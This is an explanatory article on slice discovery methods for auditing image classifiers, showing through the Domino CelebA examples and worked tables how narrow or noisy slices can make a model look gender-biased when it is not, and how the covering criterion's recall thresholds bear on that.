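# How slice discovery can make a model look gender-biased when it is not

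## What slice discovery is and what would count as gender bias

Slice discovery is a way of testing a machine-learning model. A *slice* is a set of examples that share an attribute, such as photos of people with brown hair. A *slice discovery method* (some researchers say "blindspot discovery method") is an algorithm that takes a trained model and a set of examples with known answers, and returns groups of similar examples on which the model does badly. Engineers use these methods mostly on image classifiers, but *CASPER* (2026) applies the idea to systems built on large language models.

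The groups that a slice discovery method returns do not always match the group on which the model fails. A method may return photos of women with brown hair when the model fails on everyone with brown hair. A reader may then report a gender bias that the model does not have. Whether such a report is right depends on how the method formed the groups and on what "bias" means in the report.

### Why a good average can hide a failing group

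Average accuracy weights each group by its size. If one kind of photo makes up 2% of a test set, a model can get every one of those photos wrong and still score 98%.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known medical case, a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the cases it missed noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the higher score dominated the average. The patients without a drain had not yet been treated and were the ones in danger.

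*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a widely used slice discovery method of the same name, lists three common causes of a failing slice. One is a link like that between drains and collapsed lungs, and the other two are rarity in the training data and a high rate of wrong labels within the slice. The same team's tutorial, *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, shows how easily such a link can make a model fail. They picked celebrity photos so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model was right for 99.1% of people without a necktie, but for only 51.9% of people who wore eyeglasses and no necktie.

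That failure was easy to find because the celebrity photos came with a label for eyeglasses. Most images have no such labels. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals often lack records of a patient's demographics, the device or the image quality, so failures can go unnoticed. An audit that relies on recorded attributes misses failures tied to unrecorded ones, a limit that *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also stresses. Adding labels by hand helps only with the attributes that somebody thought to label.

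Looking through the errors for patterns is the obvious alternative to slice discovery, but it is difficult. In their tutorial, Eyuboglu and colleagues show all 155 mistakes that a standard car detector made on 50,000 images and invite the reader to spot a pattern. Their method found several, including photos taken from inside a car.

### The procedure in four steps

Methods differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same outline.

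**The method represents each image as a vector**, a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that similar images get similar numbers. Some methods take these numbers from inside the model under test, while others use a separate model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. In tests on everyday images with trained classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues got slices nearly 15 percentage points more precise from CLIP's vectors than from the classifier's own. But CLIP's vectors also carry information that the tested model may ignore. Gender is easy to see in a photo of a face, so CLIP's vectors for women and men can lie apart even when the tested model errs equally on both.

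**Discovery methods cluster the vectors using information about the model's errors.** Ordinary clustering would sort photos by appearance alone. Domino, for instance, clusters on the vectors, the correct labels and the model's predictions together. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cluster only the examples that the model got wrong. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tried the same thing on chest X-rays in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, and in a single preliminary run precision more than doubled for nearly every type of vector. The drawback of clustering only the errors is that the correctly classified examples are removed before anyone looks at a slice.

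The method ranks the members of each cluster by how strongly they belong to it, and a reviewer looks at the top of the list. In the necktie demonstration, the slice held 69 photos, nearly all of people with glasses and no tie. The reviewer sees a small set of photos, most of which the model misclassified.

A person or a program can then describe what the examples in a cluster have in common. Domino does this by comparing the cluster's average vector with the vectors of thousands of phrases and returning the closest phrase. It ranked the correct name of the slice, or a synonym, first in about 35% of settings. Konforti and colleagues are wary of such descriptions because the language model that produces them has no connection to the inner workings of the model under test and may add its own biases. Eyuboglu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with embeddings learned from the web. So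 the word "woman" in a description may come partly from the program that wrote it.

Nothing in this outline compares women with men. The closest thing is a program by Liu and colleagues that looks for words more frequent in the failing slice than in a "reference slice" of correctly classified examples from the same class. That is a sensible precaution, but it would not settle a question about gender. Suppose the clustering has split the brown-haired failures into a cluster of women and a cluster of men. "Woman" will then be more frequent in the women's cluster than in the reference slice only because of the split.

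### Precision and recall

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a true blindspot as a set of images that share a concept people can understand and on which the model performs significantly worse than on the rest. Each slice that a discovery method returns is a candidate blindspot to be judged against this definition.

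*Precision* is the share of the returned slice that lies inside the blindspot. *Recall* is the share of the blindspot that the slice contains. Suppose the blindspot is "people with brown hair" and 900 photos in the test set fit that description. A method returns 90 photos, all of women with brown hair. All 90 lie inside the blindspot, so precision is 100%. The slice leaves out the other 810 photos, so recall is 10%.

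A slice can therefore have high precision and still lead to an *over-narrow description*, one that is true of every returned photo but adds a condition, here "women", that the blindspot does not have. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored success by precision alone, in practice by checking how many of a slice's top ten examples lay inside the true slice. Ten brown-haired women would have received a perfect score. Plumb and colleagues responded with a criterion they call covering, which also takes recall into account.

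### Two gender gaps

"The model is biased against women" can mean at least two things, which need different evidence. The *overall gender gap* is the difference in error rate between all women and all men. The *conditional gender gap* is the same difference between women and men who share the attribute in question, such as brown hair. The filled-in version of the invented test set shows how much the two gaps can differ.

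| Group | Photos | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with brown hair | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Men with brown hair | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Women with other hair | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Men with other hair | 700 | 35 | 5% |

The model gets 26% of the women and 15.5% of the men wrong, an overall gap of 10.5 points. But among people with brown hair, the error rate is the same for women and men. The same is true among people without brown hair, so the conditional gap is zero.

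The overall gap shows that women, as a group, get more errors from this model, and a woman who has to rely on the model has good reason to care about that. But the overall gap doesn't show the cause. If the model did worse on women than on men with the same hair color, there would be a conditional gap, and there is none. Even a conditional gap would show only that hair color doesn't explain the whole difference, since some other attribute might explain the rest.

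Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) cover the general case in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show that even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ, so a raw gap is an unreliable sign of an unfair model. They propose reweighting the whole test population until it has the same mix of the other attribute as the group under study, then comparing the two. In the invented case, 45% of all the people have brown hair, against 60% of the women. Reweighting everyone to 60% gives an error rate of 26%, the same as the women's rate, so hair color accounts for the entire gap.

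That result does not prove that the model is unbiased. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a controlled comparison can mislead when the model is poor, because it does not distinguish avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. For example, if the developers carelessly collected too few photos of brown-haired people, the conditional gap would still be zero, but the resulting harm would fall mostly on women. If the test data are a skewed sample, neither the controlled nor the uncontrolled comparison is reliable without some assumption about how the skew arose. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting both comparisons and using knowledge of the subject to choose what to control for.

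Some gender gaps remain after controlling for the obvious attribute. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the classic demonstration, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photo of the face. Their overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Microsoft's system misclassified 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men. The figures were 20.8% and 6.0% among darker-skinned people, and 1.7% and 0.0% among lighter-skinned people, so women had the higher error rate in both groups. All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

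Face++, a Chinese system, misjudged 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Shortening "darker-skinned women" to "darker-skinned people", on the theory that narrow descriptions are suspect, would have hidden this difference.

### The inference at issue

It is a mistake to conclude from slices of women that a model fails on women, though the conclusion is natural after scrolling through misclassified photos of them. The slice discovery method chose those photos because they resembled one another and the model tended to get them wrong, and that selection left out most of the evidence the conclusion needs.

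The cluster leaves out men with the same attribute. In the invented test set, the model makes 120 errors on brown-haired men. Those photos may be in another cluster further down the list, or the method may not have returned them. If the model fails as often on brown-haired men as on brown-haired women, the description should not include the word "women".

Women without the attribute are also missing. The model gets 95% of them right, so "fails on women" would be too broad even if the model had done well on brown-haired men.

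The gallery holds few or none of the examples that the model got right, and there are 360 of these among the brown-haired women alone. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photos of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% could lead a user to think that the model never gets such photos right. The error rate inside a slice depends partly on how the method picked the slice, so it should not be used as the error rate for everyone who fits the description.

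Finding no slice of women also does not show that the model works well for women. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that tools like theirs could give practitioners a false sense of security.

A full table of the four groups, with counts of correct and incorrect examples in each, would settle the matter. Buolamwini and Gebru could fill in theirs because they had labeled all 1,270 faces in their test set for both gender and skin type. People use slice discovery when they don't have such labels, so the reviewer will usually have to find the brown-haired men. That takes some work, but much less than labeling everything in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues observe that audits that start from a model's errors only need to measure the groups that have already given cause for concern.

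## The Domino example: smiling women, women with brown hair, men with glasses

The warning about false reports of gender bias comes from one row of pictures in an appendix to the Domino paper. There, Eyuboglu and colleagues showed nine slices of everyday images that their method had found, each with its three or four top-ranked photos and a few short descriptions. The middle row has three slices from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photos labeled for 40 attributes. The slices are for the attributes smiling, brown hair and eyeglasses, and their descriptions are phrases like "a photo of a smiling woman", "a photo of a woman with brown hair" and "a photo of a man with tinted glasses". All fifteen descriptions in the row contain the word woman, girl, man or guy.

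Plumb and colleagues noticed that the row could mislead. The models failed on smiling people, people with brown hair and people with glasses, but the photos showed smiling women, women with brown hair and men with glasses. A user, they wrote, "may incorrectly conclude that the model is exhibiting gender bias". They used the case as part of their argument for covering. In a few sentences of an appendix, they argued that this mistake could happen, but they did not test the claim by showing the row to people.

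The smiling slice came from a model that detected blond hair, the brown-hair slice from one that detected earrings, and the eyeglasses slice from one that detected black hair. None of the three models was meant to recognize smiles, brown hair or glasses. These odd pairings result from how Eyuboglu and colleagues made their models fail.

### How the researchers built the failures

To test a slice discovery method, researchers need models whose weak spots they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built these three models the same way as their necktie detector, by selecting training photos in which the target attribute tended to appear with a misleading clue. They call the resulting failure a *correlation slice*.

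They varied the strength of the link, measured as a Pearson correlation, from 0.2 to 0.8. The correlation determines how many photos must have both attributes:

both = (target × clue) / total + correlation × total × s₁ × s₂

Here "target" and "clue" are the numbers of photos with each attribute, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no labels. Suppose that out of 10,000 photos, 2,000 show earrings and 2,000 show brown hair. If earrings and brown hair were unrelated, 400 photos would have both. Each standard deviation is 0.4, so a correlation of 0.8 adds 1,280, for a total of 1,680. That leaves 320 people with brown hair but no earrings and 320 with earrings but another hair color. A model can get most of the 10,000 photos right by treating brown hair as a sign of earrings, but will tend to get those 640 wrong.

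Eyuboglu and colleagues define the true blindspot as the photos where the clue and the target disagree. Plumb and colleagues shorten this to "people with brown hair", which is harmless for most purposes. But the difference matters for gender, because 96% of the people with earrings in CelebA are women, according to Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*. Without them, the remaining brown-haired people should include a larger share of men than brown-haired people in general.

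### How Domino finds and describes a slice

Domino gets its vectors from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP converts images and text into vectors in the same space, so a photo and a phrase that fits it end up close together. If the vectors are long, Domino compresses them to 128 numbers to speed up the next step.

That step is the clustering. Domino treats every photo as coming from one of 25 hidden groups, called components. Each component has an average vector and a spread around it, a mix of correct labels, and a mix of predictions. An algorithm called expectation-maximization adjusts all of these to make the following quantity, the log-likelihood of the data, as large as it can:

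ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The outer sum runs over the photos and the inner one over the components. For photo i, zᵢ is the vector, yᵢ the correct label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this an error-aware mixture model.

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much the labels and predictions count. At zero, Domino groups photos by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10, so if one component makes a photo's prediction twice as probable as another does, its relative weight for that photo grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. They advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the slices contain too few errors.

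The model may do well on most of the 25 components, so Domino compares the labels with the predictions inside each one to find the failures. If the model predicts earrings for 80% of the people in a component but only 5% wear them, the differences are 0.75 for "earrings" and 0.75 for "no earrings", which add up to a score of 1.5. Domino returns the components with the highest scores.

This procedure doesn't discourage a split by gender. Suppose the model errs equally often on brown-haired women and brown-haired men. If Domino puts them in separate components, each has the same mix of labels and predictions as a joint component would, so the terms with γ are the same either way. The remaining terms mostly reflect appearance, and they favor a split if the vectors for women and men form separate clusters. Both halves would then have the same error score. Domino should return both if the list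 is long enough, but the men might be several entries below the women.

To match a slice to phrases, Domino takes the slice's average vector and subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class, such as people without earrings. It then ranks the phrases by their dot product with the result. For CelebA, the phrases came from thirty templates. Some contained the word "person", and others had the form "a photo of a … woman" or "a … photo of a man". A language model filled in the blanks to make 100,000 phrases, and the researchers kept the 10,000 it rated most probable.

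### Why a slice of women gets full marks

Eyuboglu and colleagues scored each slice by *precision-at-10*, the precision among its ten top-ranked photos. For each blindspot, they took the best score among the returned slices.

Ten brown-haired women without earrings get the maximum score, and so would ten such men, or five of each. Only the best slice counts, so the score is the same whether or not the men appear in another slice.

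The test of the descriptions has the same weakness. Domino passes if the name of the blindspot, or a synonym, appears among its top phrases. "A photo of a woman with brown hair" contains "brown hair", so Domino passes despite the extra word "woman".

Precision was a sensible first measure because earlier methods often returned slices whose photos had nothing obvious in common, and users can do little with those. Precision-at-10 penalizes such slices, but it wasn't designed to detect a coherent slice that is too narrow.

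The three CelebA examples easily passed both tests. Eyuboglu and colleagues drew them at random from the 45 cases in which the exact name of the blindspot appeared in the top five phrases and more than 80% of the top 25 photos lay inside the blindspot. These successes were a small minority, since the researchers had built 520 correlation slices from everyday images with trained models alone. Three examples are too few to show how often Domino narrows a slice by gender, but they were not picked to make Domino look bad, and all three descriptions included a gender.

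### Where the gender could have come from

Four things could have put women in two of the slices and men in the third, and they may well have worked together.

The most obvious explanation is the mix of people in CelebA. According to Celis and Keswani, women appear in 69% of the photos of people with brown hair, 65% of those of people smiling and 21% of those of people with eyeglasses. In all three cases, the majority gender is the one in Domino's photos. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) found a similar pattern by grouping the labels according to how often they occur together. Smiling was grouped with lipstick, earrings and heavy makeup, while eyeglasses were grouped with "male", neckties and gray hair. Brown hair was only weakly tied to any other label and was grouped only with bangs.

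The skew in CelebA is well documented, but it is probably too mild to explain the row by itself. In a random draw of four photos from each group, the brown-haired people would all be women 23% of the time, the smiling people would all be women 18% of the time, and the people with eyeglasses would all be men 39% of the time. All three would happen together less than 2% of the time, or about 4% of the time with three photos from each group. This calculation is rough because the blindspots are not quite the same as the full groups. Correcting for this makes the coincidence less likely for brown hair, because the blindspot excludes brown-haired people with earrings, who are nearly all women.

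The photos were the top few in a ranked list, not a random sample. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a blog post about Domino, shows six photos for each example and notes that the complete slice includes dozens. The remaining photos in the three CelebA slices are unknown, and they may include many people of the other gender.

Ranking photos by a classifier's score can turn a mild gender skew into an extreme one. Celis and Keswani trained a classifier on CelebA's attributes and ranked photos by its score for "smiling". The top 50 were all women, though about a third of the smiling people in CelebA are men. Fifty random draws from the smiling photos would all be women less than once in a billion tries. For "receding hairline", women make up 39% of the photos with the label but only 12% of the top 50.

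Their classifier is not a slice discovery method, and they did not test Domino, but Domino's ranking could do something similar. Suppose that along one direction in the space of vectors, women are at +1 and men at −1. In a cluster that is 69% women, the average is 0.38, which is 0.62 away from the women and 1.38 away from the men. If photos near the average rank higher and nothing else differs, every woman ranks above every man. The reader sees a row of women at the top of a slice that is nearly a third men, but could correct the impression by scrolling down.

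Celis and Keswani also reduced the imbalance in their own case by keeping a small reference set of photos, half of men and half of women, and scoring each candidate partly by its similarity to photos in that set. About a third of the top 50 photos for "smiling" were then of men, and the photos showed smiling people just as reliably. Methods that only avoided near-duplicates helped less, on average across the attributes, because they also varied things like the background. Someone choosing a gallery for a slice discovery method could use the same kind of reference set, without needing gender labels for the whole collection.

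CLIP's vectors may also make a blindspot look gendered. If they keep women and men well apart, Domino may split one blindspot into a women's slice and a men's slice, and scrolling down the women's slice won't turn up the men. This explanation is an inference, because Eyuboglu and colleagues do not report how far apart women and men lie in the vectors they used, or whether a slice of men with brown hair appeared further down the list of slices.

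The Domino paper's ethics statement warns that the method "may reflect societal biases when identifying and describing slices". It asks which kinds of error such a tool might miss, and whether it is less likely to identify some underrepresented groups as failing. The eyeglasses slice is an example of this concern. Only 21% of the people with glasses are women, so a method that returns the men and leaves out the women misses the smaller group. An engineer who then collects more photos of men with glasses may not improve the model for women with glasses. The paper recommends continuing to run standard evaluations on accurately labeled, representative test sets alongside Domino.

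The phrase templates are the last of the four. Eyuboglu and colleagues document that some of them contained the words "woman" and "man", but we can only infer how much that changed the descriptions. The templates can explain why a description mentions gender when "a person with brown hair" would have been accurate, but not why the photos were of one gender, because templates don't affect which photos are in a slice.

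The subtraction step probably makes this worse. Domino takes the average of a slice of brown-haired people without earrings and subtracts the average of everyone without earrings. Because 96% of the people with earrings are women, the class without earrings has a higher proportion of men than CelebA as a whole. If the slice has a higher proportion of women than that class, even if it also includes men, part of what remains after the subtraction is the difference between women and men, and phrases containing "woman" match it better.

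The necktie tutorial offers a suggestive comparison. Eyuboglu and colleagues used only templates with the word "person" there, and they report that the descriptions exactly matched the blindspot, eyeglasses without a necktie. The comparison is far from controlled, since the tutorial also had a different target, a different γ and 30 components instead of 25. Researchers could easily settle whether the templates were responsible by describing the same three slices again with every "woman" and "man" in the templates changed to "person". That would remove the gendered words from the descriptions, but readers could still notice the women in the photos.

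### Did the models treat women and men alike?

The warning assumes that these models have no gender bias. Plumb and colleagues describe the true blindspots as groups of "people" and treat gender as an artifact of the returned slices, but neither paper reports the models' error rates for women and men.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on both trained classifiers and simulated models. They drew the simulated models' predictions at random, with 40% accuracy inside the blindspot and 75% outside it. Each draw depended only on the photo's correct label and whether the photo was in the blindspot. Among blindspot photos with the same label, a simulated model could therefore do worse on women than on men only by chance. The figure's caption does not specify whether the three CelebA models were simulated or trained.

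If the models in Domino's examples were trained, there is more reason for doubt. *CAT* (2022) sorts CelebA's attributes by how unequally a classifier for each one performs on the two sexes. Two of Domino's models had to detect blond hair and black hair, and *CAT* lists both among the attributes that show bias even after training on data balanced by sex. Classifiers for smiling and eyeglasses showed little inequality, but those attributes were only the clues in Domino's examples.

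The earrings detector has a different problem. In the invented sample of 10,000 photos, 1,680 of the 2,000 brown-haired people wear earrings. If 96% of those earring wearers are women, as in CelebA overall, then women make up at least 80% of the brown-haired people in the sample. A model trained on this sample could learn to associate earrings with brown hair, or with being a woman with brown hair. In the second case, it would wrongly predict earrings more often for brown-haired women than for brown-haired men, and "women with brown hair" would correctly describe the failure. The same could be true of the blond-hair detector and smiling women, since 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women.

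Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own experiments on real photos, a smaller group within an intended blindspot may be lowering the model's performance on the whole blindspot. Researchers who build a blindspot therefore can't be sure that the model learned exactly what they intended.

The row of pictures is good evidence that a slice can look gendered when the intended blindspot is not, but weak evidence that these models were free of gender bias. Anyone with the models could test them for it in an afternoon, because CelebA has a gender label for every photo.

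### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and 700 of the women and 300 of the men have brown hair. Model A gets 40% of the brown-haired people wrong and 10% of everyone else, regardless of gender. Model B is the same except that it gets only 10% of the brown-haired men wrong. Only model B has a real gender bias among people with brown hair.

| Group | People | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
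|---|---|---|---|
| Women with brown hair | 700 | 280 (40%) | 280 (40%) |
| Men with brown hair | 300 | 120 (40%) | 30 (10%) |
| Women with other hair | 4,300 | 430 (10%) | 430 (10%) |
| Men with other hair | 4,700 | 470 (10%) | 470 (10%) |
| All women | 5,000 | 710 (14.2%) | 710 (14.2%) |
| All men | 5,000 | 590 (11.8%) | 500 (10.0%) |

A slice discovery method run on model A returns 200 photos of women with brown hair. The model got 160 of them wrong. Every photo lies inside the blindspot, so precision is perfect. The slice contains a fifth of the 1,000 people with brown hair and none of the men.

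A reviewer looking through these photos will probably write something like "the model fails on women with brown hair, with an error rate of 80%". That rate is too high even for women with brown hair. The method favored misclassified photos, so it selected 160 of the 280 misclassified photos of these women but only 40 of the 420 correctly classified ones. Among the 500 photos it left out, the error rate is 24%.

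Two natural checks for gender bias would mislead a reviewer here. Comparing the slice with brown-haired men makes the model look twice as bad for women (80% error against 40%), because the women were picked partly for being misclassified and the men were not. Comparing all women with all men also shows a gap (14.2% against 11.8%), but this overall gap comes entirely from hair color. The conditional gap, between women and men with the same hair color, is zero.

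To check properly for gender bias, a reviewer should collect brown-haired women and brown-haired men regardless of whether the model got them right. With 100 of each, the reviewer should find about 40 errors in both groups under model A, and about 40 among the women and 10 among the men under model B. The margin of error on the difference is up to 14 points at that sample size, which is small enough to tell the two models apart but too large to rule out a small bias. Even with all 1,000 brown-haired people in the test set, the margin for model A is nearly 7 points. A reviewer who finds no gap should therefore report the margin too.

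The returned slice can't replace this check, because it could have come from either model. Both make the same 280 errors on the same 700 women, and a method could return the same 200 photos for each. If the reviewer reports a gender bias from those photos, the report is false for model A, and a repair aimed at brown-haired women may leave the 120 errors on men in place. Changing "women" to "people" as a precaution makes the report false for model B and leaves out that the model's error rate is four times as high for brown-haired women as for brown-haired men.

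## The covering criterion: how much of a failure the slices must show

Suppose a model fails on 1,000 people with brown hair, 300 of them men. A slice of 200 brown-haired women can get a perfect precision score, but it would not pass the score Plumb and colleagues proposed. They measure how much of the failing group the returned slices contain between them, and count the failure as found only if that share is large enough.

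### The definitions

Take a true blindspot B and a returned slice S. Both are sets of images, and |S| is the number of images in S. *Blindspot precision* is the share of the slice that lies inside the blindspot:

BP(S, B) = |S ∩ B| / |S|

A slice *belongs* to the blindspot if its precision is at least a threshold λₚ. If λₚ is 0.8, a slice of 100 photos belongs when at least 80 of them are in the blindspot.

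Eyuboglu and colleagues had stopped there, although a slice can belong to a blindspot with only a handful of photos.

Plumb and colleagues illustrate the problem with zebras. Suppose a model fails on zebras, whether or not there are people in the photo, and a method returns "zebras with people". Every photo in the slice shows a zebra, so the slice belongs to the blindspot, but it would lead a user to a conclusion that is too narrow. The obvious remedy is to measure recall, the share of the blindspot that the slice contains:

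BR_naive(S, B) = |S ∩ B| / |B|

They call this version naive because it scores one slice at a time. If the method also returns "zebras without people", each slice may have low recall by itself, but a user who sees both has seen all the zebras. So they pool the slices before measuring:

BR(B) = |U ∩ B| / |B|, where U is the union of all returned slices that belong to B

The returned slices *cover* the blindspot if this pooled recall is above a second threshold, λᵣ. (Plumb and colleagues require recall above the threshold in one formula and also accept recall equal to it in another.) A photo that appears in two slices counts once. A slice that falls short of λₚ adds nothing to the recall, however many photos from the blindspot it contains.

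Two more scores describe how well a method did on a model as a whole:

discovery rate = blindspots covered / all true blindspots

false discovery rate = returned slices that belong to no true blindspot / all returned slices

If a model fails on brown hair and on hats, and the slices cover only brown hair, the discovery rate is 0.5. Plumb and colleagues compute the false discovery rate only over the top slices needed to reach the discovery rate, so irrelevant slices further down the list don't count against a method. They leave out models on which the method covered nothing.

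The name "false discovery rate" could mislead someone worried about false reports of bias. A slice of brown-haired women lies entirely inside the blindspot "people with brown hair", so it never counts as a false discovery, even if everyone who sees it reports a gender bias. Only the recall condition can penalize it.

The thresholds vary between experiments. For synthetic images of squares and other simple shapes, Plumb and colleagues set both λₚ and λᵣ to 0.8. For COCO photos of everyday scenes, they lowered both to 0.5 because finding blindspots is harder in real photos. In a smaller experiment on bird photos from OpenImages, they used 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for recall.

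In the synthetic experiments, they also limited each method to ten slices. The definitions imply that some such limit is necessary. Without one, a method could return every photo as its own slice. Each single-photo slice from the blindspot would then have perfect precision, and together these slices would cover the blindspot without showing the user any pattern.

### Why earlier measures were not enough

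Plumb and colleagues give three reasons for these choices, all of which follow from a person having to look at the slices and work out what the model gets wrong.

They set a fixed, high threshold for belonging because a slice can be much better than a random sample and still be mostly noise. Their example is GEORGE, a method that *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) used to cluster the blond people in CelebA. Only 6% of them are men, and an ordinary blond-hair classifier does poorly on those men. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained at least 88% of them, but as few as one in seven of its photos were of blond men (a precision of 0.14).

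That is more than twice the rate in a random sample of blond people, but the rest of the cluster is blond women. Someone scrolling through it would see about six women for every man and could conclude that the model fails on blond women, when it actually fails on blond men. A noisy slice can therefore produce a false report about gender, just as a narrow one can.

Sohoni and colleagues built the clusters to retrain the classifier, not for people to read. Even these noisy clusters raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group from about 40% to 54%.

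Plumb and colleagues added recall to prevent conclusions that are too narrow, and their example is Domino's CelebA row. They pooled the slices because users can combine what they see in different slices into a more general statement, and they thought this would be very hard for an algorithm to do. They report that some methods worked on their synthetic benchmark only because the score pooled the slices.

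Sohoni and colleagues reported recall as well as precision, so their results show how the criterion works on real models. The table applies it to two of their groups: blond men, and benign skin lesions photographed without a colored patch. The single-cluster figures are minimums that the best cluster met or exceeded in every run.

| Returned cluster | Precision | Recall | Both thresholds 0.8 | Both thresholds 0.5 |
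|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, using the classifier's own vectors | 0.14 | 0.88 | does not belong | does not belong |
| Blond men, using vectors from a separate image model | 0.93 | 0.68 | belongs, does not cover | covers |
| Lesions without a patch, best single cluster | 0.99 | 0.59 | belongs, does not cover | covers |
| Lesions without a patch, clusters combined | over 0.99 | over 0.97 | covers | covers |

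The skin lesions are a good argument for pooling. GEORGE often split the lesions without a patch into several clusters. No single cluster was sure to contain much more than half of them, but together the clusters contained nearly all. A score based on the best single cluster would have counted this as a failure, even though the method had found the group.

### The brown-hair case in numbers

In the invented test set, a model fails equally on 700 women and 300 men with brown hair. The slice of 200 women has a recall of 0.20, which is too low to meet any of the thresholds above.

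Now suppose the method returns all 700 women in one slice, but none of the men. Precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.70, so the slice covers the blindspot at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A researcher using the COCO threshold would record that the method had found the failure on brown hair, while a reviewer looking at its output would see only women.

If the method also returns a slice of 250 brown-haired men, the pooled recall rises to 950 out of 1,000, or 0.95, and the two slices cover the blindspot at either threshold. But the men count toward recall only if their slice is precise enough. If it also contains 100 men with other hair colors, its precision is 250/350, or 0.71. At a threshold of 0.8, the slice no longer belongs to the blindspot, and recall drops back to 0.70.

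If women made up 85% of the people with brown hair, a slice with all of those women and no men would have a recall of 0.85 and would pass even at a threshold of 0.8.

### When the threshold rules out a one-sex slice

The general rule follows from the definitions, although Plumb and colleagues do not state it. A slice that contains only women cannot have a recall above the women's share of the blindspot, so the criterion rules out a women-only result only when the recall threshold is higher than that share. If most of the people in the blindspot are men, the threshold must be higher than the men's share to rule out a result limited to either gender.

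A threshold of 0.5 gives almost no protection against a gendered reading. Unless the blindspot is exactly half women and half men, one sex makes up more than half of it, so a slice containing all members of that sex will pass. At 0.3, even a slice of the minority sex can pass.

The three CelebA examples show how much the result depends on the threshold. By Celis and Keswani's counts, women are 69% of the people with brown hair and 65% of those smiling, and men are 79% of those with eyeglasses. If those full groups were the blindspots, a slice of the majority sex would pass at a threshold of 0.5 in all three cases and fail at 0.8, though only by one percentage point for eyeglasses. If the model failed on blond people, 94% of whom are women in CelebA, a slice of women would pass even at 0.9.

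Even with a higher threshold, the slices can overrepresent women. In the brown-hair case, slices that contain all 700 women need only 101 of the 300 men to exceed 0.8. Those slices would still be 87% women, and the men could all be far down the list.

The precision threshold matters for gender too. Suppose a method returns 1,400 photos of women, half of whom have brown hair. Precision is 0.50 and recall is 0.70, so at the COCO thresholds the slice both belongs to the blindspot and covers it. The most obvious thing the photos share is that they show women, so a reviewer might leave out hair color and report that the model fails on women. The benchmark would still count the brown-hair failure as found.

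Lenient thresholds can also hide a real gender bias. Model B in the same invented test set fails on the brown-haired women but not on the men, so its true blindspot is the 700 women. A method that returns all 1,000 people with brown hair has blurred the one fact that matters, and its score is the mirror image of the women-only slice:

| Model's true blindspot | Returned slice | Precision | Recall | At 0.8 | At 0.5 |
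|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with brown hair | the 700 women | 1.00 | 0.70 | does not cover | covers |
| 700 women with brown hair | all 1,000 people | 0.70 | 1.00 | does not belong | covers |

In both rows, the lower figure is the women's share of the people with brown hair. If that share were 85%, both mistakes would pass at a threshold of 0.8. The more lopsided the group, the harder it is to tell from these scores whether a model fails on everyone in it or only on the majority sex. A researcher who wants a benchmark to detect either mistake should look up the share first and set both thresholds above it.

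A simpler precaution would be to report recall separately for women and men in the blindspot. In the first row of the table, recall would be 100% for women and 0% for men, a gap that no choice of threshold could hide. This requires gender labels, which CelebA has.

### Is a narrower slice sometimes better?

Many later researchers have continued to measure precision. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports the precision of the top 10 and top 25 photos, along with average precision. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead reuses the synthetic benchmark of Plumb and colleagues.

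Some papers that don't measure how much of a failure their slices cover give reasons. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can describe errors at different levels of detail, so returned and true slices may split or merge and need not match one to one. Recall then depends heavily on the rule for matching them. The paper does report a recall of 0.90, but this is the share of true slices that a language model judged to match some returned description. It doesn't measure how many of the images in those slices the method returned.

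Konforti and colleagues go further and argue that narrow slices are desirable because a broad group can contain several distinct failures. In their example, "young" blond men and blond men with "rosy cheeks" might be separate problems. A measure that is highest when one slice contains the whole group could hide the difference. Besides the precision of the top ten, they measure the precision of the whole slice, which they admit may favor many small slices over a few large ones.

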